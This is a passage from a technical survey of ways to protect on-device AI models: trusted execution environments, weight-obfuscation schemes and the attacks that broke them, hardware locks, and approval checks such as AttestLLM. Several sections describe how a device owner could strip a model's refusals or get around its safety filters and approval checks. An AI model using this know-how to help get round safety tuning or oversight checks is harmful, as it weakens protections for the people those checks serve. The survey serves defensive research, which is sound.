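Arm plans to build similar isolation into its chips with its Confidential Compute Architecture, whose protected virtual machines need neither TrustZone nor a trusted main hypervisor. Abdollahi, Maheri and colleagues (2025), in *An Early Experience with Confidential Computing Architecture for On-Device Model Protection*, ran complete models in it, the largest being the 1.1-billion-weight TinyLlama. The processor executed 17 to 22 percent more instructions than in an ordinary virtual machine. No compatible chip existed at the time, so they used Arm's simulator,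 which counts instructions accurately but can't predict speed. They also ran the models without an accelerator. The architecture can encrypt a protected virtual machine's memory, which is its main attraction for locking a model. Moon and colleagues expect this encryption to defeat attempts to read the weights off the memory circuits.

### A model on loan

The clearest attempt to use a TEE to restrict the person running the machine was on servers. *Exploration of secure hardware solutions for safe AI deployment* (2023), from the non-profit Future of Life Institute, describes a demonstration the institute built with the start-up Mithril Security. In it, a borrower wants to run a custodian's valuable model on the borrower's own server. The custodian wants to keep the weights from the borrower, track how much the borrower uses the model, and be able to shut it off. The institute suggests that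 the United States could lease advanced models to allied countries this way.

Mithril Security's *Technical collaboration with the Future of Life Institute* describes the demonstration, which uses SGX, Intel's technology for creating an enclave, a protected area of memory that the rest of the server can't read. The enclave starts without a model, contacts the custodian's server and sends an attestation report. The custodian checks that the enclave is running the right code on the right hardware, agrees on an encryption key with it and sends the model. Before every answer, the enclave checks with the custodian's server that the user has requests left. If the custodian turns that server off, the enclave stops answering. Mithril Security writes that the enclave acts as "an AI DRM for the custodian".

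The enclave needs permission for each answer, so a borrower who cuts the connection can no longer use the model. With ordinary attestation, by contrast, a device that already has the model can avoid further checks by staying offline. On a phone, the same rule would prevent offline use, which is one of the main reasons to run a model on the device.

The demonstration proves little about the lock. It ran COVIDNet, a network that checks chest X-rays for signs of COVID-19, on an ordinary processor. The instructions for trying the system use rented machines in Microsoft's cloud, where the renter has no physical access to the chip. The Future of Life Institute says the system is not necessarily ready for use, because of its performance and because some hardware attacks still need countermeasures. Intel has also dropped SGX from consumer devices, according to Abdollahi and colleagues, so nobody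 could simply move the demonstration to a current home computer.

### The attackers the designs leave out

Each of these designs assumes that an attacker can take over the normal operating system. They differ in what must be trusted, but none is claimed to stop an attacker who can physically tamper with the chip.

| Design | Attacker it is meant to stop | What it trusts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
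| TZ-LLM | Someone who controls the normal operating system, its apps or other programs in the secure world | The chip, the secure operating system, the small driver and the program running the model | Physical attacks on memory, side channels, attacks on the encryption |
| FlexServe | Someone who takes over the kernel after a clean start | The chip, the secure world and the small hypervisor | Physical attacks, side channels |
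| ASGARD | Someone who controls the normal operating system | The chip, the hypervisor, the secure world and the virtual machine | Physical attacks, side channels |
| Arm's new architecture, as simulated | A device's user, or software in the normal world | The chip, Arm's isolation software and a third party that checks the virtual machine | Physical attacks, side channels |
| Mithril Security's enclave | A borrower who runs the server | Intel's chip and the code in the enclave | Some hardware attacks, which still need countermeasures |

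Wang and colleagues list a "curious user" among the people who might steal a model, but they exclude attacks that require physical access to the device. They do so because TrustZone doesn't encrypt memory, a problem they leave to future chips. The excluded attacks are the hardest part of protecting a model from the device's owner.

Side channels are indirect signs of what a program is doing, such as how long it takes. TZ-LLM reveals the sizes of the model's parts and the duration of the accelerator's jobs to the normal operating system. Wang and colleagues argue that these reveal the model's structure but not its weights, and knew of no public case in which someone had stolen a phone language model's weights through a side channel. Moon and colleagues add that side-channel attacks that recover weights tend to require physical access, which a device's owner has but a malicious app does not.

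The case that the designs withstand even the attacks they do cover also rests mostly on argument. The papers on TZ-LLM, FlexServe and ASGARD explain why each attack they consider should fail, but what they measure is speed and memory. BlindAI, the software used in the Mithril demonstration, did get an outside security audit. Goudarzi, Aumaitre and Tofighi Shirazi, writing for the security company Quarkslab, describe a time-limited test of its server-side components against a list of known threats. Mithril no longer maintains BlindAI.

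### Refusals inside, filters outside

If the hardware protection holds, it protects safety tuning well, because an owner who can't read the weights can't fine-tune them. Running the whole model inside the TEE exposes none of the weights, unlike partition schemes, which run most of the model on an ordinary accelerator. Swapping in altered weights is also difficult, because TZ-LLM verifies the file as it loads. FlexServe also signs each answer together with a fingerprint of the request, so a remote server can check that the answer came from the protected software.

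Safety filters are more exposed. On the Mac that Simon traced, two safety models ran in a separate process from the main model. If a maker moved only the main model into a TEE, the owner could still alter the filters. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that if an ordinary app sends the requests, someone who controls the kernel can change the model's inputs and outputs, and can even edit the app so that it no longer checks the signature. That person could also bypass a filter in the app, although the weights would stay secret and the model's own refusals would remain intact.

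The remedy is to put the filter inside the TEE too, and release an answer only after it passes the filter. Two safety models of 300 million weights each, like those on Simon's Mac, would together need only 150 megabytes of memory if Apple compressed them to 2 bits per weight. The delay may matter more, because the filter has to examine at least part of an answer before the user sees any of it. None of the phone prototypes includes a filter, so their results don't show how long that would take.

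Even with the filter inside, the owner would still control the model's input. Apps often add standing instructions to a user's request, for example to tell an assistant which subjects to avoid. If those instructions come from the normal world, an owner who has altered the app can rewrite or delete them, so the TEE would have to add them itself. It could also limit how often the owner can try new wordings. Abdollahi and colleagues suggest building an expiry date or a maximum number of answers into the protected virtual machine, after which it would shut itself down. The maximum would hold only if the owner couldn't reset the count by restarting the virtual machine.

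## Experiments that protect only part of a model

Partition schemes keep only a small part of a model in the TEE, such as a few layers or some secret numbers. The ordinary accelerator does the rest, using weights that the owner can read, though they are often disguised. This is faster than shielding the whole model, which *No Privacy Left Outside* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2023) estimates would make it about 50 times slower. That estimate assumes that the TEE has no accelerator. Prototypes such as TZ-LLM have since given it access to one, which weakens the case for splitting the model. But those prototypes change the accelerator's driver or rely on a hypervisor, and partition schemes don't need to do either.

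### Disguising weights with cheap arithmetic

Most of a language model's work consists of multiplying a row of input numbers, x, by a table of weights, W. Suppose a tiny layer has two inputs and two outputs (a semicolon separates the rows of each table):

W = [1 2; 3 1], x = (1, 2)

xW = (1·1 + 2·3, 1·2 + 2·1) = (7, 4)

To disguise W, the TEE can multiply each column by a secret factor and then shuffle the columns. In matrix form, the disguised weights are W′ = WDΠ, where D holds the factors and Π does the shuffling. If the factors are 2 and 5 and the two columns swap places, then:

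D = [2 0; 0 5], Π = [0 1; 1 0], W′ = [10 2; 5 6]

The accelerator receives W′ and calculates xW′ = (20, 14). The TEE swaps the two results to get (14, 20), then divides them by 2 and 5 to get the correct output, (7, 4). In general, xW = (xW′)Π⁻¹D⁻¹.

This saves time because undoing the disguise takes much less computation than the multiplication. For a layer with n inputs and n outputs, the accelerator does about n² multiplications per token and the TEE does about n divisions. In BERT, a small language model used in many of these experiments, n is 768.

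Many schemes also hide the input. The TEE adds random numbers r to x and later subtracts their effect, because (x + r)W − rW = xW. With r = (4, 1) and the undisguised W, the accelerator receives (5, 3) and returns (14, 13). The TEE subtracts rW = (7, 9), which leaves (7, 4). However, someone must calculate rW in advance for every new r, which takes as much computation as xW. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) concerns weaknesses in schemes that prepare their noise this way.

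Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* that adding an independent random number to every weight would hide the weights very securely. But to correct the result, the TEE would have to multiply the input by a full table of random numbers, which is about as much work as the original multiplication. A disguise is only worth using if it has a simple structure that the TEE can undo quickly, and attackers can also use that structure.

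### Filling the gaps with a public model

Zhang and colleagues reviewed 15 published designs and tested one from each of five types. In most earlier evaluations, researchers had assumed that an attacker could learn little more from the exposed part of a model than from the model's answers. Zhang and colleagues gave the attacker a public pretrained model as well as the exposed part, which is realistic because developers usually build a specialised model by fine-tuning a public one.

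The attacker replaces the hidden weights with weights from the public model, then trains the combined model on the protected model's answers, using fewer queries than 1 percent of the number of examples in the original training set. The baseline attacker faces a fully protected model and has only its answers and the public model.

The table gives the accuracy of the stolen copies. The middle column covers one of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, in which a model called ResNet18 sorts pictures into 100 categories. The last column averages all 12, relative to the baseline.

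| Scheme | What the TEE protects | Copy's accuracy, ResNet18 | Average relative to baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | Nothing | 81.63% | 4.28× |
| DarkneTZ | The last layer | 70.11% | 3.92× |
| Serdab | The first four layers | 78.01% | 4.03× |
| Magnitude | The largest 1 percent of weights | 74.84% | 3.91× |
| SOTER | A random 20 percent of layers; the rest are rescaled | 79.28% | 3.76× |
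| ShadowNet | The steps between multiplications; the weights are disguised | 78.51% | 4.28× |
| Whole model in the TEE | Everything | 15.41% | 1.00× |

On average, ShadowNet's disguise protected the model no better than having no protection. The attacker could recover 95 percent of the weights it disguised.

Putting more of the model in the TEE helps only when hardly anything remains outside. Zhang and colleagues looked for the smallest protected share that reduced theft to the baseline in the four schemes with an adjustable split. On average, the TEE had to do between 82 and 95 percent of the calculations. The share required also varied unpredictably. With the last layers protected, one network needed 39 percent of its calculations in the TEE for one dataset and 100 percent for another.

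### Keeping the private training separate

According to Zhang and colleagues, all five schemes have this problem because the developer splits the model only after training on private data has changed weights throughout it. Their alternative, TEESlice, splits the model before this training. It uses a public model as a fixed backbone and attaches small private "slices", the only parts trained on the private data. The accelerator runs most of the backbone, and the TEE runs the slices. During training, TEESlice repeatedly removes the least useful slices as long as accuracy stays within 1 percent of the original model's.

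The TEE then did only about 5 percent of the calculations. Stolen copies averaged 1.23 times the baseline accuracy, much closer to the result under full protection than with any of the five older schemes. In one case, though, the copy reached 31 percent accuracy against a baseline of 15 percent. The researchers varied the number of queries from 50 to 30,000 and found no statistically significant difference between TEESlice and full protection.

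TEESlice barely reduced the models' accuracy. On a desktop computer with Intel's SGX and a graphics card, it was 6 to 47 times as fast as running a model entirely inside the TEE, but unprotected models were 1.4 to 12 times as fast as TEESlice.

These results are convincing for a maker whose valuable contribution is a specialised skill added to a public model. They don't help a maker who has spent heavily on the backbone and wants to keep it secret, because TEESlice leaves the backbone unprotected.

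### Directions that survive the disguise

Makers who want to protect all of a model's weights still need to disguise them. *Game of Arrows* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) reports a weakness that nearly all disguising methods that need little computation share.

Each column of weights can be drawn as an arrow. In the example above, the original columns are (1, 3) and (2, 1), and the disguised columns are (10, 5) and (2, 6). The disguise changes the arrows' lengths and order but not their directions. For example, (2, 6) is (1, 3) made twice as long. Fine-tuning usually changes directions very little, so if the model's public ancestor has the columns (1.1, 2.9) and (2.1, 0.9), the disguised columns are easy to match to the public ones. Similarity is usually measured by the cosine of the angle between two arrows, which is 1 when they point the same way. The cosine between (2, 6) and the first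 public column is 0.999, compared with 0.66 for the second.

Real columns have hundreds of numbers, which makes accidental matches much less likely. Wang, Dong and colleagues tested five disguises on four models, with seven datasets. Their attack recovered the weights with over 98 percent accuracy. The stolen copies performed 1.67 times as well as those made from a fully protected model, compared with 1.70 times for copies made from an unprotected one. The attacker needed the public ancestor, a small number of the model's answers and control of the device, but never broke into the TEE.

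They proposed a repair called ArrowCloak, which adds a different multiple of one secret arrow, v, to each column, so the columns' directions change too. If v = (3, 4), the TEE could add v to the rescaled column (2, 6) to get (5, 10), and 2v to (10, 5) to get (16, 13). To correct the output, the TEE calculates xv = 11 once. When the accelerator returns 25 and 42 for the two columns, the TEE subtracts 11 from the first and 22 from the second, then divides by 2 and 5 to get (7, 4) again. In their tests, ArrowCloak cut the attack's success to within about 10 percent of what full protection allows. On an Intel SGX machine, it was 2.83 times as fast as running the whole model in the TEE.

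About a year later, Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) broke this repair. Their paper, *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure*, showed that using the same secret arrow for every column leaves a pattern across the whole table. They matched at least 99.92 percent of the disguised columns to their originals, and the rebuilt classifiers gave the same answer as the protected ones on 94 to 99.5 percent of test inputs. The attacker needs only the public ancestor and the exposed weights, which is less than the attacker in *Game of Arrows* needs, and never has to query the protected model.

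Wang, Dong and colleagues had also offered a mathematical argument for ArrowCloak's security. They rewrote the task of recovering the weights to look like Learning with Errors, a problem that cryptographers believe is hard. This doesn't prove that recovering the weights is hard, because an easy task can also be written in the form of a hard one. As Liu and colleagues point out, a proof would instead have to show that anyone who could break ArrowCloak could also solve Learning with Errors.

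Using more secret arrows makes the model harder to rebuild accurately. In a test with BERT, the rebuilt model agreed with the original on 95.5 percent of inputs when 64 arrows were used, but on only 48 percent with 512. The task was to tell positive from negative reviews, so 48 percent is no better than guessing. But for a BERT layer with 768 inputs and 768 outputs, correcting for 512 arrows takes 2 × 768 × 512 multiplications per token, a third more than the 768² in the layer itself, so the disguise no longer saves the TEE any work.

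In September 2026, Zhou and colleagues proved that the weight disguises in seven published schemes are special cases of one formula, W′ = (W + S + L)DΠ. S changes a small fraction of the weights, and L is a mask built from a few secret vectors. They then attacked the general formula and five of the schemes. Across ten combinations of model and task, the stolen copies averaged 90 to 91 percent accuracy, compared with 91.1 percent without protection and 62.5 percent with full protection.

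One of the five was LoRO. Xiong and colleagues (2025) had reported in *LoRO* that stolen copies were slightly worse than the fully protected baseline and that the method took only 1.49 times as long as an unprotected model. Another was the shuffling scheme from *TransLinkGuard* (2024), a paper that had described the scheme's security as exceptional.

Zhou and colleagues propose a stronger disguise that mixes columns with one another and rows with one another. On average, it brought stolen copies down to the fully protected baseline. The team tested it only against their existing attack, which they didn't adapt to the new disguise, and they don't claim that it is secure in general. ArrowCloak also did well against the attack its inventors designed it to stop.

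These schemes may not be very light in practice. In an unoptimised prototype, one block of BERT protected by ArrowCloak took 923 milliseconds to run, of which the accelerator's calculations took about 6. Most of the rest went on moving data in and out of the TEE and undoing the disguise.

### CoreGuard, AegisGuard and DistilLock

Li, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *CoreGuard*, want to protect a general-purpose model whose backbone is the valuable part, and to avoid most of the traffic between TEE and accelerator. They estimate that using ShadowNet on Llama-3-8B would require 448 transfers for one pass through the model. With a 128-token prompt, that comes to about 1.3 gigabytes, or 1.3 seconds at TrustZone's typical speed. (They assume the same delay for every token of the answer, which seems too pessimistic, since a phone can store its work on earlier tokens.)

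CoreGuard shuffles rows instead of columns, so a layer works only if its input arrives in the same shuffled order. Swapping the rows of the example gives [3 1; 1 2]. The ordinary input (1, 2) produces the wrong answer, but the swapped input (2, 1) produces (7, 4). The layers in the first half of the model stay unshuffled. The TEE shuffles the input once, around the middle of the model. Each later layer then produces output already shuffled for the next, so the TEE isn't needed again during that pass.

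Li and colleagues report that CoreGuard is as secure as putting the whole model in the TEE, with no loss of accuracy and "negligible overhead". Other researchers have examined the design but don't seem to have attacked it. Wang, Dong and colleagues list CoreGuard among the schemes that fail to hide directions. Zhou and colleagues broke the similar shuffling in TransLinkGuard but did not test CoreGuard.

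However, both of those attacks rely on a public model from which the protected one was derived. A maker that trains its own base model and never publishes it would deny attackers this starting point, which makes CoreGuard's intended use a harder target. The advantage may not last, because a leak of one version would give attackers a model similar to the next.

*AegisGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is closer to TEESlice. It is for models with adapters, small sets of extra weights that learn from private data while the main model stays fixed. Keeping all the adapters in the TEE is slow because data must move between the TEE and the accelerator so often. AegisGuard therefore protects only the adapters that would most help someone steal the model and leaves the rest on the accelerator. The paper reports that stolen copies reached about 39 percent accuracy, the same as with full protection.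 Compared with earlier partition schemes, AegisGuard cut the delay by a factor of two to three and the TEE's memory use by a factor of four.

AegisGuard relaxes TEESlice's rule that nothing trained on private data should leave the TEE. Its security depends on correctly identifying which adapters are safe to expose, and a new attack could change which ones are safe. Neither of the 2026 attack papers tests AegisGuard.

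Mohanty, Kang and colleagues proposed DistilLock in 2025 to prevent unauthorised distillation, the copying of a model from its outputs (cited in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, 2026). A TEE can't hide the model's answers from the device's owner, but it can hide the probabilities the model gave to each possible word, which make copying much more efficient. The 2026 attack papers don't cover DistilLock either.

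### Stealing abilities and removing refusals

These experiments measure whether an attacker can steal a model's capabilities. Zhou and colleagues, for example, count a theft as successful if the copy's accuracy on a classification task is within five percentage points of the original's. Their tasks include judging the tone of a review and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. None of these tasks calls for a refusal, so the results provide no direct evidence about safety tuning.

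An attacker who steals the model could very probably fine-tune its refusals away, because the stolen weights are readable. The attacks may not work as well on a chatbot as on a classifier, but they probably do when the chatbot was built from a public model, since they recover the weights themselves and two of Zhou and colleagues' four test models were small language models from the Qwen family. In that case, though, an owner who only wants a chatbot without refusals could fine-tune the public model instead.

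An attacker's failure to steal a skill is much weaker evidence that the refusals can't be removed. To steal a skill, the attacker has to reproduce something the maker taught with a large private dataset. Removing refusals can take only dozens of examples, so a disguise might hide enough of the model to ruin a copy but still leave enough exposed for the attacker to remove the refusals.

The owner may not need to copy the model. The TEE keeps running its part of the model on the owner's phone, so the owner could try altering the exposed weights there. The attack studies mostly don't consider this. Wang, Dong and colleagues, and Zhou and colleagues, both assume an "honest-but-curious" attacker, who records everything but runs the model as intended. Li and colleagues do consider an attacker who fine-tunes the locked model, but only to make it good at a new task.

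A partition scheme can guard against such changes by checking the accelerator's work, as TEESlice does. The TEE picks secret random numbers s and calculates Ws in advance. For any input x, a correct result y satisfies ys = x(Ws). If s = (1, 2) in the earlier example, then Ws = (5, 5) and x(Ws) = 15. The correct output (7, 4) also gives 7·1 + 4·2 = 15, but if the owner has altered a weight and the accelerator returns (8, 4), the total is 16 and the TEE can stop. The check takes little computation, and it protects the integrity of the exposed weights even if they don't stay secret. But an owner who has recovered all the weights can avoid the check by running the model without the TEE.

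If TEESlice's private slices contain the safety tuning, the owner could also leave them out and run the public backbone, which never had that tuning. The model would lose the maker's specialised skills, but an owner who wants a general chatbot may not mind. If the refusals are in the backbone instead, the owner can download it and fine-tune them away. The same applies to adapters on a public model. With AegisGuard, some of the adapters responsible for refusals may also end up outside the TEE, because it chooses which adapters to protect by their value to a thief.

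A direct test would start with a chatbot that reliably refuses harmful requests and protect it with one of these schemes. The attacker would fully control everything outside the TEE, and could alter the exposed weights and leave out the private part. The researchers would then grade the result the way Hossain and colleagues graded tampered open models. Nobody appears to have published such a test for any partition scheme.

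## Tying models to chips, and chips to approved models

Once an owner has copied a model's weights from a phone, anyone can run them on another machine. Some researchers have tried to prevent this by changing the model so that it works only on certain hardware. Others have built checks that make the hardware run only approved models.

Locking a model requires a key that the owner can't copy along with the file, and such a key is hard to provide with software alone. MMGuard, an Android system that *SoK* (2026) describes, rewrites a model so that it gives correct answers only with a key derived from the app's signature. But the app has to compute that key on the phone, so an owner can study or change the code that does it. Researchers have therefore looked for keys in the hardware.

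### Soft locks

*Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware* (Clifford, Saravanan and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes soft locks, which make a model slower or less accurate on the wrong hardware, from hard locks, which make it useless there.

Their soft locks exploit the fact that AI chips support different shortcuts. Some chips can skip weights that equal zero, so developers speed a model up by setting unimportant weights to zero, which is called pruning. Other chips save time by calculating with coarser numbers. Clifford and colleagues fine-tune a model to work in one format and fail in another, by minimising

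L(authorised) + λ · (ε − L(unauthorised))²

where L measures the model's errors in each format. The first term rewards good answers in the authorised format, while the second pushes the errors in the other format towards a high target, ε. The number λ sets the balance between them.

After this training, a network that sorts pictures into 100 categories was still 76 percent accurate. When the researchers set a quarter of its weights to zero, its accuracy fell to about 1 percent, no better than guessing. Locking a network to one number format was less dependable. One network's accuracy fell from 90 to 28 percent when it was moved from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers, but an attempt to lock the network to one of two 8-bit formats left it only 47 percent accurate even in the authorised format.

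An attacker can try to defeat the lock by retraining the network. With locks aimed at 5 or 25 percent pruning, retraining never brought the image networks back to the accuracy of an unlocked network in the same format. With a lock aimed at 50 percent, most of the accuracy returned after about five passes through the training data. An attacker can instead add random noise to the weights, which takes much less computation and needs no training data. This restored much of the accuracy in some setups and hardly any in others.

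The attacker can also imitate the authorised format in software, which roughly halved the speed of a language model with 2.7 billion weights. An owner who wants to fine-tune a copied model on a PC would probably accept the slowdown.

### Keys made from a chip's quirks

For a hard lock, the maker encrypts the weights with a key computed from a measurable property of the chip, called a fingerprint. The simplest fingerprint that Clifford and colleagues tried is the number of clock cycles a graphics card takes to add numbers repeatedly. It has at most 20 bits, or about a million possible values. On a small test model, trying every b-bit fingerprint would take 0.3 × 2ᵇ seconds of processor time, which is under four days for 20 bits.

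Transforming the weights before encrypting them makes guessing the key slower. A wrong key normally produces numbers that are obviously not weights, but with the transformation it produces plausible weights, so the attacker has to run the model to check each guess. Guessing then takes 1.3 × 2ᵇ seconds, or about 16 days, and would take longer for a larger model. But the attacker can divide the work among many processors, and someone with the same type of card can read off the fingerprint instead of guessing.

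A much stronger fingerprint comes from a physically unclonable function, or PUF, which uses tiny manufacturing differences between chips. For example, when a chip's fast memory (SRAM) powers up, it settles into a pattern of ones and zeros that is nearly the same each time but differs from chip to chip. This pattern gives more than 256 bits, far too many to guess, but Clifford and colleagues note in a 2025 poster that using it requires firmware support that is missing.

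*Toward Deployable Hardware Roots of Trust for Edge AI* (Li and Merchant, 2026) surveys 37 designs that use software to get such fingerprints from existing chips. Most designs that use SRAM can read it only when the device starts. Designs that let ordinary memory decay and record which bits change typically take one to six minutes. Designs that deliberately run memory too fast take 3 to 90 milliseconds, but they need control over the memory's timing that a phone may not allow.

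All of these designs have a more basic problem when the attacker is the owner. Low-level software has to read the fingerprint, and Li and Merchant warn that an attacker who controls the operating system may therefore be able to request it repeatedly, or record it and replay it later.

Clifford and colleagues state that their locks don't defend against someone with physical access to the authorised hardware, and that none of the locks provides security on its own. The locks are useful against someone who has only the model file, but not against the phone's owner, who also has the hardware.

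### Sealing a few layers

*On-Device DNN Model Binding with TPM-Backed Selective Layer Encryption* (Bang and Lee, 2025) ties a model to one device with a key in the device's Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security component that can use a key without revealing it. The maker encrypts only the layers that matter most for the model's task and removes the originals from the model file. These layers stay encrypted if the model is copied to another device. When the model loads, the TPM can first check that the device started with approved software. The program then decrypts the layers one at a time and wipes each decrypted copy after use.

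They tested this on a Raspberry Pi 4, a small hobby computer, with a TPM that runs as software inside TrustZone. Sealing two layers of an image-recognition network increased the time for the first answer from 100 to 127 milliseconds but did not slow later answers.

The model is fast because it runs in the normal operating system, but Bang and Lee concede that someone with administrator control can observe the decrypted weights in memory. The sealing therefore protects a copied file, but not the model while it runs on its owner's device.

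### Putting the lock in the accelerator

The key would be harder to reach if only the accelerator's circuits used it. *LLA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) proposes this for language models. It shuffles weights much as CoreGuard does, but a small switching network in the accelerator uses a secret key to reorder the input to match. The maker can publish the shuffled weights because they are useless on other chips.

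A language model can still work after a lot of damage, so LLA shuffles the few internal values that affect the answers most. It mixes those values together first, because otherwise an attacker could find the most important ones and unshuffle only those. A 7,168-bit key increased computation by less than 0.1 percent.

The researchers attacked four language models, each with four or eight billion weights, for up to two hours per attempt. Their attacker could also query an intact model, as a phone's owner can. The attacks restored at most 86 percent of the shuffled values to their original positions when 256 were shuffled, and at most 38 percent when 8,192 were.

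These results are promising, but the experiments didn't cover some important attacks. Li, Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker with enough computing power might train a replacement for the whole locked block. They also didn't give the attacker the public model from which the locked one was derived. Other researchers broke many partition schemes by using such public models. The experiments ran on a workstation, so nobody has yet tried to extract the key from a real chip of this design.

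LLA also assumes that the attacker can't run unauthorised models on the accelerator. This seems necessary because an owner who could feed the circuit chosen numbers might learn how it reorders them. A lock that ties the model to the chip may therefore need an approval check as well.

The most extreme option is to build the weights into the chip. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) reports that a chip from Taalas produces about 17,000 tokens a second for one user, roughly ten times as many as a graphics processor. According to heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon*, the chip can run only one model, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

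Even this chip allows changes to the model's behaviour. Taalas says it supports fine-tuning through low-rank adapters, so an owner might be able to train away the model's refusals without changing the silicon. A maker could leave out adapter support, but then nobody could fix the model's mistakes either.

### AttestLLM, step by step

*AttestLLM* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) presents an approval check for language models on small devices. The check is meant to stop resellers and others in the supply chain from replacing the model that the device maker installed. The model runs in the normal operating system, while a TEE repeatedly checks samples of it.

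Before shipping the device, the maker hides a watermark in the model, a secret pattern averaging 20 bits per layer. The maker slightly adjusts each layer's weights until the layer's activations (the numbers it outputs) for a set of secret test inputs produce the right bits when multiplied by a secret table. Layers more sensitive to changes carry fewer bits. Compressing the model disturbs the pattern, so the maker adjusts the weights again afterwards.

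On the device, a timer in the TEE triggers a check after every 100 tokens. The TEE picks layers at random, two to six of them depending on the model, and copies them into a protected virtual machine with 512 megabytes of memory. It runs the layers on the stored test inputs and compares the resulting bits with the secret pattern, and the model is stopped if even one bit is wrong. Between checks, a hypervisor monitors the memory that holds the weights, so that nobody can pass the check with one model and run another.

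Zhang, Zhao and colleagues tested six models with 1 to 15 billion weights, each compressed to 4 and to 8 bits per weight. Every layer of the watermarked models passed the checks, and no layer of the unmarked versions did. The watermark barely affected the quality of the answers. The checks added 8 to 9 percent to the time per token and about 7 percent to the energy used.

In the researchers' tests, running the whole model in the TEE made each token take 473 to 626 percent longer, but that version had to process the model in small pieces. Because TZ-LLM slowed token generation so little, speed is no longer a strong reason to leave the model outside the TEE.

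Because each check covers only some layers, an altered model can get through by luck. If someone alters t of a model's n layers and the TEE checks k layers in each of r rounds, the chance of escaping every check is

(C(n − t, k) / C(n, k))ʳ

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k layers from n. For Llama3-8B, with 32 layers, four checked per round and four altered, the chance is 57 percent for one round and 0.4 percent for ten, or 1,000 tokens. If only one layer is altered, it rises to 87.5 percent for one round and 26 percent for ten. The experiments don't show how few layers someone would need to alter to remove a model's refusals.

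Zhang, Zhao and colleagues considered three kinds of attack but tested only one, in which they fine-tuned Llama3-8B on ToxicChat, a collection of conversations between users and chatbots. When they retrained four layers, all four failed the check, and when they retrained the whole model, every layer failed. They argue that the other two attacks, forging the watermark and showing the TEE an approved model while running a different one, would not succeed either.

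That argument assumes a trustworthy operating system, since the hypervisor relies on it to report which memory holds the weights. An owner who has taken over the kernel could make it report a different part of memory. AttestLLM is good at recognising altered weights, but Zhang, Zhao and colleagues haven't shown that it can make an uncooperative owner's phone present the weights it is actually using.

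### A proposal for safety certificates

AttestLLM approves only models that the device maker has marked. In August 2026, a post on the forum LessWrong, *What If We Enforced AI Model Safety At the Level Of GPUs?*, proposed a general check in which graphics processors (GPUs) would refuse to load any model without a safety certificate, much as browsers expect websites to have a certificate for encrypted connections. The author reasons that GPUs are a good place to enforce safety rules because advanced open models will need scarce chips, made mostly by Nvidia.

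This is one person's suggestion, and the author asks readers for help with its main difficulties. Nobody knows how to establish that a model is safe, so the author suggests certifying only that it is the unaltered version its maker released. Because this would also block harmless fine-tunes, the author would apply the rule only to dangerously capable models. The post leaves open who would issue the certificates and why Nvidia would agree to restrict what its customers can run.

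The proposal would put the check in CUDA, Nvidia's software for running calculations on its GPUs. One reply recommended building it into the chip instead, as Apple does to stop its devices from running software it hasn't signed. It also relayed an expert's view that Nvidia's attestation technology probably hasn't had much testing and may contain exploitable flaws. Attestation alone also wouldn't be enough, since an offline device can avoid it.

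The author also mentions building a proof of concept on SEV-SNP, a TEE technology from the chipmaker AMD, but gives no results. The author sees economic incentives and industry agreement as bigger obstacles than the engineering.

### Hard cases for an approval check

A hobbyist who teaches a model Welsh grammar changes its weights, and so does someone who removes its refusals. AttestLLM would reject both versions. An issuer could approve harmless fine-tunes one by one, but it would have to test each for hidden changes, and many people would share or sell their models without waiting for approval. Exempting less capable models, as the forum post suggests, would probably exempt every model small enough to run on a phone.

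A device could instead run everything except models on a banned list. The simplest way to recognise a banned file is by its digital fingerprint, but changing a single weight gives the file a new one. An owner can also re-encode the whole model without affecting its answers. LLA relies on this kind of re-encoding, in which the maker reorders and mixes a layer's internal values and then changes the surrounding weights to compensate. A list of approved models would block the re-encoded copy, but it would also block every legitimate model that nobody has submitted for approval.

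The device also has to detect when a program is running a model. A language model mostly does multiplication and addition, which games and photo editors also use. If the accelerator requires a certificate, an app can avoid the check by running the model on the phone's main processor. This is much slower for a large model, but smaller models need less computation. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues say their hypervisor would halt a separate model that skips the checks, but they don't explain how it would detect one inside an unrelated app.

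A chip could try to detect the typical pattern of a model's calculations, as Nvidia did with cryptocurrency mining, but programmers can rearrange the calculations to avoid detection. Approving every program, not just every model, is more reliable. Even then, web browsers run code from any site the owner visits, and that code can include a small model.

Older devices have no such check. The forum post predicts that the newest GPUs will need new versions of CUDA that include it, and that older GPUs will be inefficient for the largest models. That may be true of frontier models, but a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B runs even on a Raspberry Pi 5, though very slowly, according to heise online. *The Open-Weight Paradox* acknowledges that full governance through chips isn't yet available for most hardware.

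### Who would sign, and what the signature would mean

The maker of a model could easily sign a statement that a file is the one it released, and an independent body could do the same for many makers. But such a certificate would not show that the model is safe, because a maker can release a model that was never trained to refuse harmful requests. Website certificates have a similar limit. Many confirm only that the holder controls the web address, so a fraudulent shop can get one.

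A certificate of safety would require an agreed test, a pass mark and someone to take responsibility for mistakes. Testers might also find a way around a model's refusals after approving it. The issuer could then withdraw the certificate, but an offline phone wouldn't receive the notice. Expiring certificates would solve this, but would also disable the model for honest owners who stay offline too long, or for everyone if the issuer closes.

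A chipmaker that issued certificates could favour its own or its partners' models, and a government could use certificates to suppress models for political reasons. Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, argues that strict licensing and surveillance of AI models would probably be ineffective or counterproductive and would concentrate power. He is discussing policy, not approval checks in chips, but the objection applies at least as strongly when hardware enforces the licence.

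The best argument for approval checks is that most owners won't bother to evade them, so even an imperfect check would reduce casual misuse, including misuse of free models. But the people most determined to cause harm are also the most likely to get around the check, and every owner would lose some freedom to choose what to run.

This trade-off looks better for large data centres than for phones. *One implementation of regulatory GPU restrictions*, a 2023 forum proposal, concedes that no obfuscation lasts forever against a very capable opponent who holds the hardware. It relies partly on tracking who has the chips, to make it harder to gather hundreds of thousands of GPUs for misuse. But someone who wants to run a phone-sized model without refusals needs only one computer that lacks the check.

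## Laboratory attacks on the protected hardware

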